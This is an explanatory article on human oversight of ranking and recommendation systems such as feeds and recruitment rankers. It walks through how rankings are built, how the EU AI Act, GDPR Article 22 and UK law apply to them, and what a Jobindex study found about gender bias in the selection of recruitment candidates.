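# Human oversight of ranking and recommendation systems

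## How a ranking is produced and what there is to review

A ranking system is software that puts items in order for a particular person or purpose. Search engines order web pages, social media services order posts, streaming services order films, and recruitment software orders job applicants. A system that also picks the items, without waiting for a query, is usually called a recommender system, though it works in much the same way. A ranking system produces a ranked output, an ordered list in which each item's place depends on all the others. Human oversight means that a person can follow what the system does and step in when it goes wrong, as some laws on AI now require. An ordered list contains no single decision to reverse, unlike the familiar case of oversight in which a person checks one decision, such as a refused loan, and reverses it if necessary. It therefore takes some work to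 say what a person overseeing a ranking would check.

Two invented examples show how much the amount to review can vary. In one, an employer receives 400 applications for a vacancy, a recruitment ranker puts them in order, and the recruiter opens the first 20. In the other, a social media feed shows 300 posts a day to each of 10 million users, which makes three billion impressions a day (an impression is one showing of one item to one person).

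### From candidates to a score

A large service cannot run its best model over everything it holds each time someone opens the app, so engineers build the ranker in stages. Fast methods gather candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that resemble ones the user liked, and slower methods then narrow them down. *Denoising Neural Reranker for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which each stage uses a more sophisticated model than the one before to narrow the set, so that the service stays accurate within strict limits on response time. *UniRec* (2026) uses 2024 logs from a six-stage system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video service. The stages hold 8,000, 3,000, 500, 100, 10 and finally 6 candidates.

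For the employer with 400 applications, the pool is small and already complete, but some applicants may be filtered out before any scoring. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (Zhao and Wei, 2026), a review of recruitment AI, reports that working systems still use hard filters alongside the newer models. A missing licence or a wrong postcode could be enough to exclude someone.

Next, a model predicts how the person will respond to each remaining candidate. *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of recommender systems, lists the typical inputs as the user's profile, the item's attributes, and circumstances such as the time of day and the device. One model often makes several predictions at once, such as the chance of a click and the time a user will spend. *DRanker* (2026) describes the Disney+ homepage ranker, which produces an engagement score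 and an expected length of engagement for each title. Disney+ trained the ranker on several months of viewing history, hundreds of millions of samples in all, and retrains it frequently during the week.

It is harder to define what a recruitment ranker predicts. Whether an applicant meets the stated requirements, whether the recruiter will respond, and whether the applicant would take the job are separate questions. Zhao and Wei warn that using a single "match score" for all three makes systems hard to compare and easy to oversell.

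A system that makes several predictions about each item must combine them to rank the items. Cooper and Chapman, in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*, describe a common method. The designers give each prediction a fixed weight, and the system multiplies each prediction by its weight, adds the results and sorts the items by their totals. The model, the weights and the filters make up the ranking rule, which turns inputs into ranked outputs.

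A small example shows how much hangs on the weights. Suppose that a given user has a 0.20 chance of liking post A and a 0.01 chance of replying to it. For post B the chances are 0.10 and 0.03. A like counts 1 and a reply counts *w*, so

score = (chance of a like × 1) + (chance of a reply × *w*).

| Weight of a reply (*w*) | Score of A | Score of B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24 | 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.22 | A |
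| 5 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | tie |
| 6 | 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.26 | 0.10 + 0.18 = 0.28 | B |

Someone who raises the weight from 4 to 6 has made a decision about replies in general. That person has probably never seen post A or post B, and no one has made a decision about either post.

Real weights are further apart than these. When Twitter, now X, first published its feed's code in 2023, Social Media Today listed weights of 13.5 for a reply and 0.5 for a like, a ratio of 27 to 1. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* counts about sixty predictions per post in a later release and puts the ratio at 10 to 1, though it is a weaker source because it is a blogger's AI-assisted reading. Either ratio would place B well ahead of A. The weights multiply predicted chances, and JOPR notes that the designers set them higher for rare actions partly because a tiny probability would otherwise barely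 affect the total. The 10 to 1 ratio therefore doesn't mean that X considers one reply as good as ten likes.

Changing a weight can noticeably change what people see. In August 2026 Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of users seeing "ragebait", posts that provoke angry answers. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported his claim that a 15-fold boost to that prediction for friends' posts then cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. This is an insider's claim, not a measurement. The 15-fold figure also does not fit well with JOPR's reading of the code, in which the boost adds 15 to a base weight of 5, making it four times as large.

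### Re-ordering and display

A list sorted only by score can be monotonous, with one prolific author taking half the places, so most systems re-order it after scoring. The standard method, which *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) summarises, picks items from a list longer than the service needs, balancing relevance against variety. According to JOPR, X also marks down repeated authors, so that an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%.

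That discount can reverse the result in the table. If a reply counts for 6, B leads A by 0.28 to 0.26. But if B's author has another, higher-scoring post in the same list, B keeps only 62.5% of its score, or 0.175, and A ranks above B again. X's model scores each post independently of the other candidates, so a post's score can be correct while its position still depends on the other posts in the list.

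Posts can still be removed or moved between ranking and display. JOPR finds that X selects 50 posts and shows 35, keeping the rest in reserve because checks on what a user may see come after the ranking and remove some posts. Placing advertisements can then move the ordinary posts. An overseer, the person assigned to monitor a system and intervene in it, therefore cannot establish from a record of the scores what appeared on any user's screen.

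### Position bias and the cut-off

People tend to look at and choose items near the top of a list regardless of merit. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026), in *All Eyes on the Ranker*, point out that this position bias turns minor differences in relevance into large differences in attention. The scores of posts A and B in the table never differ by more than 0.02, but one of them goes first, so their exposure, the attention each can expect from its position, may differ far more than their scores do.

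A ranking may also have a cut-off, the position below which the system shows nothing or people rarely look. In the recruitment case, it falls between the 20th and 21st applicants, whose scores may differ only in the third decimal place. The recruiter reads the 20th application but never opens the 21st or the 379 below it. The employer would probably say that it had rejected nobody at this point, which is true in the sense that no person turned those applicants down.

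Cut-offs also apply at earlier stages, where no user or recruiter can see them. Kuaishou's system removes 7,994 of every 8,000 candidates between the first stage and the last. Rezk and colleagues cite work by Jaenich and others which found that exposure depends more on getting into the candidate set than on the position an item then receives, and that fairer re-ranking at the end is unlikely to fully repair a bias from the first stage. An overseer who looks only at finished lists would miss this kind of fault, because the lists don't show which items were removed.

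Position bias also gets into the training data, because users click on what they see, which is what an earlier version of the ranker placed high. Zhao and Wei point out that in recruitment, click and application rates mix up exposure, preference and qualification. A model trained on such records may treat a low past position as a sign of low merit.

### Four things a person could review

The narrowest thing a reviewer can examine is *one item's place*. Suppose an applicant in 57th place complains. The reviewer can check whether the software misread a date or overlooked a qualification, but whether 57th is the right place depends on the 399 other applicants. If the reviewer moves the applicant up to 15th, everyone from 15th to 56th drops one place. The person who was 20th, who has not complained and will never know about the change, is now 21st and goes unread.

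*One list* can have faults that none of its items has. For example, twenty strong applicants may all come from the same two employers, or every post in a feed may be defensible but concern the same murder. Users already seem to consider the list as a whole. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults on social media, participants weighed the diversity and balance of a whole feed instead of judging posts in isolation. However, a single list is weak evidence about the system. If 4 of the top 20 applicants are women, that may reflect the ranker, the pool or chance.

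A reviewer can instead examine *the ranking rule*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) proposes that platforms publish all the input data they use and the complete list of weights for the system as a whole, because the weights reveal which values have more or less influence. Someone chose the weights, so a reviewer can ask for the reasons. But the weights are only part of the rule. A reader of the code could see that a reply has a weight of 6 without knowing why the model gives post B a 0.03 chance of getting one. According to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, earlier releases of X's code openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, but the biases of a later version are built into a trained model and no longer written in the code.

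The rule also changes, so a review of it is nearly worthless without a date. Platforms adjust their weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute noted when Twitter first released its code. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on X's releases, a user named Mick records the weight on a predicted "not interested" going from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, with three values in between.

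The last thing to review is *the pattern across many lists*, because some effects exist only there. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports a study of 715 X users which found that posts at odds with a user's stated values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. A few such posts in one feed would not have established this. Similarly, a recruitment ranker's tendency to put older applicants lower might show up across several hundred vacancies, but it cannot be established from one. However, reviewers can be nearly certain from a pattern that the ranker treated some older applicants badly and still be unable to identify one whom the recruiter should have seen.

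A favorable finding about one of these objects does not show that the others are sound. For example, a recruiter who finds all 20 opened applications well placed has learned very little about the other 380. Zhao and Wei argue something similar about evidence in recruitment. They separate results about a pair (one applicant and one job), a list, a whole case and an eventual outcome, and hold that a claim at a broader level needs new evidence.

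### Approving outputs and monitoring a system

Writers on oversight distinguish two roles for a person. A human *in the loop* approves each output before it takes effect, while a human *on the loop* monitors a system that acts by itself and intervenes when something looks wrong.

People cannot approve every impression in the feed. Spending ten seconds on each of three billion impressions would take about 8.3 million hours a day, the full working day of more than a million people. Checking posts one at a time is also the wrong way to find a fault in a list or a pattern, and users would have to wait for their feeds. Anyone who oversees the lists of such a system therefore works on the loop, and needs some measure to watch and some control to use.

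In the recruitment case, a recruiter chooses whom to interview but opens only 20 of the 400 applications. Reading all of them at five minutes each would take about 33 hours, which is possible, but an employer willing to spend that time would have less need of a ranker. The recruiter is in the loop for the 20 opened applications, but nobody is in the loop for the other 380, or on the loop unless someone monitors how the ranker behaves across vacancies. Zhao and Wei's coding scheme for recruitment systems has one label for workflows where a human makes the final decision and another for those with an automated intermediate step. This employer's process fits both, and describing only the human decision would leave out what happened to 95% of the applicants.

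The amount of work also depends on what counts as an output. Cooper and Chapman write that product teams run thousands of experiments a year to test design changes to their systems. A person could plausibly approve each change to the ranking rule before it reaches users, which would put them in the loop for the rule and leave them on the loop for the lists. Thousands of approvals a year would be a heavy load for a small team, but no team could make three billion a day. However, the approver would be judging a weight of 4 against a weight of 6 without seeing most of the posts that would change places.

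## Which rankings the human-oversight laws cover

Two bodies of European law provide for human oversight of rankings. The EU's AI Act imposes oversight duties based on an AI system's purpose, whether or not a person checks its output. Data protection law, here the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, gives people rights against decisions that no person really made. A recruitment ranking system can fall under both, but a social media feed usually falls outside the oversight rules of both.

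### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems, the permitted AI systems with the strictest duties. It divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops or markets the system, and the deployer, which uses it. For the employer with 400 applications, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. A company that builds its own ranker is both. The definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* exclude anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes, so a person scrolling through a feed is not a deployer.

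The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* first requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them in, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a recruitment ranker might build a screen that shows the applicants just below the cut-off and instruct the deployer to read some of their applications.

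Paragraph 4 lists five abilities that the provider must give the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- (c) to interpret the output correctly, with the tools available;
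- (d) to decide in a particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) to intervene in the system's operation, or to bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

An overseer may have all five of these abilities without ever using the last two. The list doesn't require anyone to approve each output before it takes effect. Paragraph 5 does require this for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features), but not for shortlists. Two competent people must separately confirm a biometric match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

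Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers must also tell people when a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses makes or helps make decisions about them. Each of the 400 applicants should therefore learn that the employer used a ranker, though not what position it gave them.

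### When the duties begin

No employer has to comply with these rules yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the rules for listed uses such as recruitment start on 2 December 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation of 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. The rules for AI in products that have their own safety laws start on 2 August 2028.

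One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard can presume that its system meets the matching requirements of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies designing oversight into a ranker therefore still have no official standard for it.

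The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the cut-off as 2 August 2026 in one passage, but a passage on financial institutions gives it as the date the high-risk rules start to apply, which is now sixteen months later.

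It is also unclear what would count as a significant change in design for a ranker. If a provider retrained its recruitment ranker as often as Disney+ retrains its own, the ranker could become very different from the version first sold without anyone redesigning it.

### Rankings of people

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in Annex III of the Act. Annex III is a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services and democratic processes. A system's purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

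Point 4(a) of the annex covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the public, gives CV-sorting software as its example of a high-risk use in employment.

In draft guidelines published on 19 May 2026, the European Commission interprets "evaluate" broadly to include both scoring and ranking. A system counts if it appreciably influences who gets the job, for instance by putting some applicants ahead of others, even if it doesn't make the final decision. In one of the draft's examples, which closely resembles the case of the employer with 400 applications, a tool compares CVs with a job description and gives recruiters scores, a list such as "top 5 candidates", or labels such as "high fit". Another tool searches professional sites and an agency's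 own files, then shortlists people who may never have applied. A third sorts applicants by risk after a background check, so that an employer can give some of them lower priority before anyone opens their files.

The employment entry also covers people who are not looking for an employer. The Commission includes an online platform that ranks self-employed workers for consumers who need a task done, because the order affects who gets the work. Point 4(a) applies to natural persons, including sole traders, but not to companies. A system that evaluates people is covered even if it also evaluates companies, so a marketplace listing both plumbing firms and self-employed plumbers would be covered, while one listing only firms would not.

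The table sets out how the draft treats some common rankings.

| What the system ranks, and for whom | High-risk? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants, for a recruiter | Yes | It influences who goes forward |
| Self-employed workers, for consumers | Yes | It shapes access to future work |
| Vacancies, in an employment agency's system | Yes | It affects which jobs people see |
| Vacancies, in a jobseeker's own tool | No | The jobseeker controls it, outside the hiring process |
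| Applicants, for a university | Yes | It can determine who gets in |
| Courses, for a school pupil | No | It informs the pupil's own choice |
| Waiting emergency calls, for a call-taker | Yes | It sorts the calls by urgency |
| Political parties, for a voter | Yes | It can steer the vote |
| Posts, in a general social media feed | No | Nobody intends it to influence votes |

The two rows on vacancies show that systems with the same ranked output can be classified differently. An employment agency's system and a jobseeker's own tool might produce identical lists from one CV, but their classification depends on who controls the system and whether it forms part of recruitment. Commercial job boards are harder to classify because they have features of both. A board that orders vacancies for a candidate resembles the jobseeker's tool. But employers often pay boards to show vacancies to likely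 applicants, which resembles targeted job advertising, and the Commission counts that as high-risk where it meaningfully affects access to jobs.

A recruiter can also rank applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, for example by giving it 400 CVs and asking for the best 20. The European Commission would treat the chatbot as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently rule out uses such as recruitment. An exclusion in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing contradicts it. If the provider has properly ruled out recruitment, an employer that uses the chatbot to rank applicants anyway may take on the provider's duties, including the duty to design for oversight, which few employers could fulfil for a chatbot they did not build.

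Some rankings are too simple to count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. The Commission accepts that a voting-advice application with a fixed questionnaire and fixed scores may not qualify. The same presumably applies to a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience, although it can rank an applicant just as low as a trained model can.

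The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, but the guidelines may still influence enforcement. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, predicts that the supervising authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a provider that departs from it will need well-reasoned documentation. Consultation on the draft ran until 23 July 2026, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by late November. The Commission's publication page still calls the text a draft. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published on 24 November, reports on a different draft, a template for the fundamental rights assessments that some deployers must make.

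### Human sign-off and the Article 6(3) exemption

According to the European Commission, a high-risk hiring ranker stays high-risk even if a recruiter remains in charge. The class depends on the system's purpose, which adding a person does not change. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so it would make little sense for that oversight to exempt them. In the "top 5 candidates" example, recruiters can review and override the tool's recommendations, but the tool is still high-risk because its ranking is a primary input to their decisions.

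Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary on the draft, notes that human involvement may help a provider show that a system does only a narrow or preparatory task. Article 6(3) could then exempt the system even though its use is on the list.

To claim the exemption, a provider must show that the system does at least one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already finished, does preparatory work for an assessment, or detects patterns in past decisions. A system that detects patterns must not replace or influence a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter. The European Commission reads all four conditions narrowly, because they rest on the idea that the system does not materially influence the decision. The provider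 decides for itself whether the system qualifies, records that judgement and registers the system in an EU database. The authorities can later overrule the provider, and can fine it for misclassifying the system to get around the rules.

Rankings rarely fit any of the conditions for exemption. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a narrow procedural task, but scoring or ranking them is not. In an example about visas, the Commission would exempt a system that files documents into fixed folders and marks duplicates, but not one that hides documents or ranks them in a way that evaluates them. The Commission confines the preparatory condition to general inputs, such as references to the relevant rules, and excludes any specific evaluation of the case in hand. A ranked list of applicants is therefore unlikely to qualify, even though it arrives before the recruiter has read anything.

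This boundary is hard to draw for recruitment search tools. The draft exempts a system that organises CVs into a database for recruiters to search, but not a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, finds matching profiles and produces a shortlist. But the exempt database also has to show its search results in some order. Sorting them by predicted relevance, unlike sorting them alphabetically, would evaluate the candidates. If 300 people matched the query, that order would probably determine whose CV the recruiter opened.

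The European Commission treats several AI systems as one when together they materially influence an individual decision. A provider therefore could not split a ranker into parts, describe the stage that discards applicants before scoring as mere indexing, and accept duties only for the stage that orders the remaining applicants.

The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which appears to rule it out for most rankings of people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, reliability or interests. Simply classifying people by age or height need not be profiling, because it involves no prediction or judgement, but a ranker that predicts how well an applicant suits a job does seem to qualify. In its recruitment examples, the Commission nevertheless rarely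 relies on profiling. It usually argues that the tool materially influences the outcome, which leaves a provider some room to dispute how much influence is material.

The ban on profiling can also apply to tools that employers use for oversight. The Commission exempts a system that checks past hiring decisions for bias if it uses anonymised records and evaluates no identifiable person. A system that detects deviations by evaluating individual recruiters' characteristics profiles those recruiters and is high-risk. An employer that uses a tool to identify which recruiters follow the ranker too readily could therefore have a second high-risk system.

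### Feeds and the Parliament's 2023 proposal

Annex III has no entry for social media feeds. The nearest is point 8(b), which covers systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. The European Commission considers general content recommenders outside its scope, even if the political posts they carry sway opinion, because they are not intended to influence votes. A specialised recommender that targets political advertising is covered.

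The European Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 would have gone further, adding an entry for the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend their users' content. It defined "very large" as in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which sets the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU. The entry would have applied Article 14 to feeds such as TikTok's and Facebook's, but a service with 44 million users could have run the same ranker with no duty of human oversight.

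Negotiators for the Parliament, the member states and the Commission dropped the proposal. They reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act as published in 2024 has no such entry. The talks were private, so it is hard to say exactly why they dropped it. The usual explanation is overlap with the Digital Services Act, which already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their recommenders. The draft guidelines describe the same division between the two laws.

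The exclusion need not be permanent. The European Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses without a new act of Parliament if they fall within one of the eight existing areas and carry a comparable risk. Feeds might qualify under the area covering democratic processes, though adding them would reverse the legislators' deliberate decision to leave them out.

### When a ranking is a decision about a person

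The AI Act can cover a ranking system even if no one identifies a decision that the system made. Point 4(b) of Annex III, on managing workers, refers to "decisions", but the European Commission interprets the word broadly. In its view, an employer's omission can be a decision, and a system can be intended to make decisions even when a manager formally makes them, as long as the manager relies significantly on the system's output.

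Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In cases of contract or consent, the person must still at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of such a decision. Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 covers any automated processing, so a spreadsheet that sorts job applicants by experience could fall under it.

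Article 22 can apply to a company that supplies scores even when its customers make the final decisions. In its SCHUFA ruling of 7 December 2023 (case C-634/21), the Court of Justice held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The case began when a person whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also said that the lenders make the decisions, a defence that score suppliers could easily use before the ruling.

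The Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a probability. The calculation was profiling, so it met the condition of automated processing. To assess the effect on the person, the Court relied on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. It also considered a narrower reading, in which only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. The applicant might then not get a proper explanation from anyone, because the agency would not have to give one and the bank would not know how the score was calculated.

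Whether a ranking is covered then depends on how much people rely on the score, which is a question of fact. Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to an algorithm that the public employment service used to estimate jobseekers' chances in the labour market and sort them into three groups. Advisers formally made the final decision, but the court held that this did not settle the question. It sent the case back to examine more closely how far the algorithm's result determined what the advisers did.

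In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22) that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. Handing over a formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. If the company objects that the explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, a regulator or court must weigh the competing interests.

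### From a score to a position

Unlike a credit score, an applicant's position also depends on the 399 other applicants. That seems a weak basis for a provider to argue that its ranker has decided nothing about this applicant in particular. The test in Article 22 is whether automated processing led to the decision and whether the decision seriously affects the person. The decision does not have to rest on that person's data alone. A bank that lent each day only to the ten applicants with the best scores would be unlikely to escape the SCHUFA ruling just because each decision also depended on other applicants' scores.

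The test of strong reliance works differently for a list because reliance varies with position. The recruiter reads the first 20 applications and may disagree with the ranker about every one. The ranking determines the result for all of the other 380, which is a closer link than the "almost all" in SCHUFA. On this reasoning, one ranked output can contain 380 automated decisions and 20 made by a person. No court appears to have said this, but it follows fairly directly from asking how strongly the employer relied on the ranking for each applicant.

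The employer might reply that the recruiter decided to stop at 20. The recruiter did choose how many applications to read, and may have stopped only for lack of time, whereas a bank usually sets its threshold in advance. But the ranking determined which applications the recruiter read. The employer would have a better defence if it could show that recruiters look further down the list. If its logs showed that they open a third of the applications ranked 21st to 60th, and choose which by some means other than the ranking, then reliance on the ranking would be weaker for those applicants. Nothing would change for applicants ranked below 60th.

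Explanations are harder to carry over from credit scoring to rankings. A credit agency can tell someone that a higher income would have raised their score past the lender's threshold. An employer that reads only the top 20 applications could tell the applicant in 21st place that a slightly higher score would have got theirs read, but this would be true only of that vacancy and those competitors. The explanation would also reveal roughly what the 20th applicant scored, which would call for the balancing of interests set out in Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

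SCHUFA's reasoning is harder to apply to the many rankings whose effects become serious only through repetition. A refused loan or a missed interview is a single event with obvious consequences. A self-employed cleaner, by contrast, loses very little by appearing eighth in one customer's search results, but may lose their living if this happens in every search for a year. Article 22 refers to "a decision", and it is unclear whether a court may add up the small effects of thousands of placements to find one significant effect.

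Two Dutch cases suggest that courts may consider more than the immediate effect of a single automated decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to explain how its automated system allocated rides among waiting drivers, although any one ride is worth little. Platform workers have since gained specific protections in the EU's Platform Work Directive. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for Danny Mekić, an X user whose account the platform had automatically made harder to find. The court treated the restriction as an automated decision that affected him significantly, partly because he used the account for his work.

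Mekić could point to a restriction specific to his account, but the author of an ordinary post ranked 40th cannot. A reader who sees one post before another is affected far less than someone who is refused a loan. For most of the three billion impressions in the feed example, therefore, Article 22 gives neither the author nor the reader a right to human intervention.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

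The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 in February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was the result of profiling.

A decision that fails the test is not necessarily unlawful. The old rule prohibited significant automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new one keeps tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. For other significant decisions, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

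The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, described what counts as meaningful human review in the AI guidance it wrote under the old law. Reviewers must take an active part and not just routinely apply the system's recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it. They should also weigh and interpret the recommendation, and consider all the available data and other relevant factors.

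A recruiter who carefully reads the first 20 applications and feels free to reject the top one would probably satisfy this description for those 20 applicants, but a recruiter who invites people in ranked order until the interview slots are full would not. Nobody looked at the remaining 380 applicants' data or weighed any recommendation about them.

The employer could argue that it made only one decision, whom to interview, and that the recruiter was heavily involved in it. The Act does not say how to divide such a process into decisions, but it defines a significant decision by its effect on the individual whose data the organisation uses, which favours looking at each applicant separately. British courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account but are not bound by it, because the Court of Justice issued it after the UK had left the EU. Ministers can also specify by regulation what counts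 as meaningful human involvement, and they could use this power to say whether choosing from the top of a ranked list qualifies.

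## What people do when they review a ranked list

A person who reviews a yes-or-no decision can correct it in either direction. A bank employee, for example, can approve a loan that the software refused or refuse one that it approved. A recruiter who reads only the top of a ranked list can reject applicants there but cannot add anyone from further down. Suppose that 40 of 400 applicants are suitable and the ranker puts 14 of them in the first 20 places. A recruiter with perfect judgment who reads only those 20 will reject the six unsuitable applicants but still miss the other 26 suitable ones.

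That recruiter will probably think well of the ranker, since 14 of the 20 applicants they reviewed were good. Recruiters see the unsuitable people whom a ranker places too high, but they rarely find out about the suitable people whom it places too low.

The people just below the cut-off may also be no worse than those just above it. In *Humble AI in the real-world*, Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025) tested how much candidates' ranks could vary on a widely used hiring platform. They assumed that a recruiter would see 50 people from a pool of 1,000. They repeatedly blanked out random parts of each candidate's data and rescored the candidate to find the range of ranks each one could take. Most of the ranges overlapped so much that the candidates were indistinguishable.

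Nair and colleagues then compared the platform's original top 50 with the top 50 by average rank for 16 job listings. Judging by their similarity scores, the two shortlists shared 41 people for a pharmaceutical warehouse job, 12 for a ReactJS developer, and none for a business development manager. For 15 of the 16 listings, the shortlists had fewer than half their names in common. The size of the difference depends partly on how much data the researchers blanked out, and nobody knows the correct order for a real vacancy. Still, a recruiter who carefully reads all 50 profiles cannot tell that a slightly different calculation would have produced mostly different people.

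The list also influences how people judge what they do read. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for EU institutions, warns that a system's output can frame the available choices and steer a person towards one of them. A ranked list does this both by leaving items out and by ordering the rest.

### Recruiters and recommendations at Jobindex

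Jobindex is Denmark's largest job portal and also a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023 the software has started each search with a list of 100 recommended candidates, ordered by how well a model predicts they will match the job. Recruiters can work through the list and then search for more people, or skip it and use a keyword search that involves no AI. The screen hides names, photographs, dates of birth and gender.

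*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Kaya works at Jobindex. The recruiters used the ranked list for 37,070 jobs and skipped it for 21,695. They contacted 1.35 million people, or about 23 per job. To study gender, the researchers used the gender jobseekers had stated, or inferred it from first names if they hadn't stated one.

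Their measure compares the chances of women and men:

ratio = (share of available women selected) ÷ (share of available men selected).

A ratio of 1 means equal chances, and 0.8 means a woman's chance of selection was 80% of a man's. The table gives the average over the 27 months. The "top picks" for a job are the first names on the list, in the same number as the recruiter contacted, so they are the people Jobindex would have contacted if it had done so automatically.

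| Who was selected | Jobs | Female-to-male ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The system's full list of 100 | All | 0.642 |
| The system's top picks | All | 0.699 |
| The system's top picks | List used | 0.710 |
| People contacted from the list | List used | 0.791 |
| People contacted through manual search alone | List skipped | 0.813 |
| People contacted through manual search after using the list | List used | 0.876 |
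| Everyone contacted, from list and search combined | List used | 0.854 |

Women were underrepresented at every stage, most of all in the system's own selections. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the model may have learned a bias from the years when recruiters still saw names and photographs. The ratio rose as recruiters paid closer attention. Among the recommended candidates, it was 0.650 for those whose summaries the recruiters saw, 0.743 for those whose CVs they opened, and 0.791 for those they contacted.

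Kaya and Bogers conclude that people and AI together produced the fairest lists, and that human oversight can reduce algorithmic bias. The figures fit that conclusion, but recruiters chose when to use the list, based partly on how difficult a job seemed and which industry it was in. The jobs where they used the list therefore differed from the start from the jobs where they didn't.

### How much of the improvement came from oversight

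The headline comparison, 0.854 against 0.813, is between jobs where recruiters used the system's list and jobs where they skipped it. But the system's own top picks also differed between these groups. They scored 0.710 where recruiters used the list and 0.699 over all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 where recruiters skipped it. A gap of about 0.03 therefore existed before any recruiter acted, and it could explain much of the final gap of 0.041. (Kaya and Bogers give the final gap as 0.063 in their text, which does not match their own table.) The calculation is rough because the ratios are averages of monthly figures, but it leaves little that one can safely credit to the combination of human and AI.

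A comparison within the same jobs is more convincing. Where recruiters used the list, the top picks had a ratio of 0.710 and the people they contacted from it had a ratio of 0.791, which closed a little over a quarter of the gap between the top picks and parity. The full list of 100 had a lower ratio than the top picks, so recruiters did not get this result merely by reading further down.

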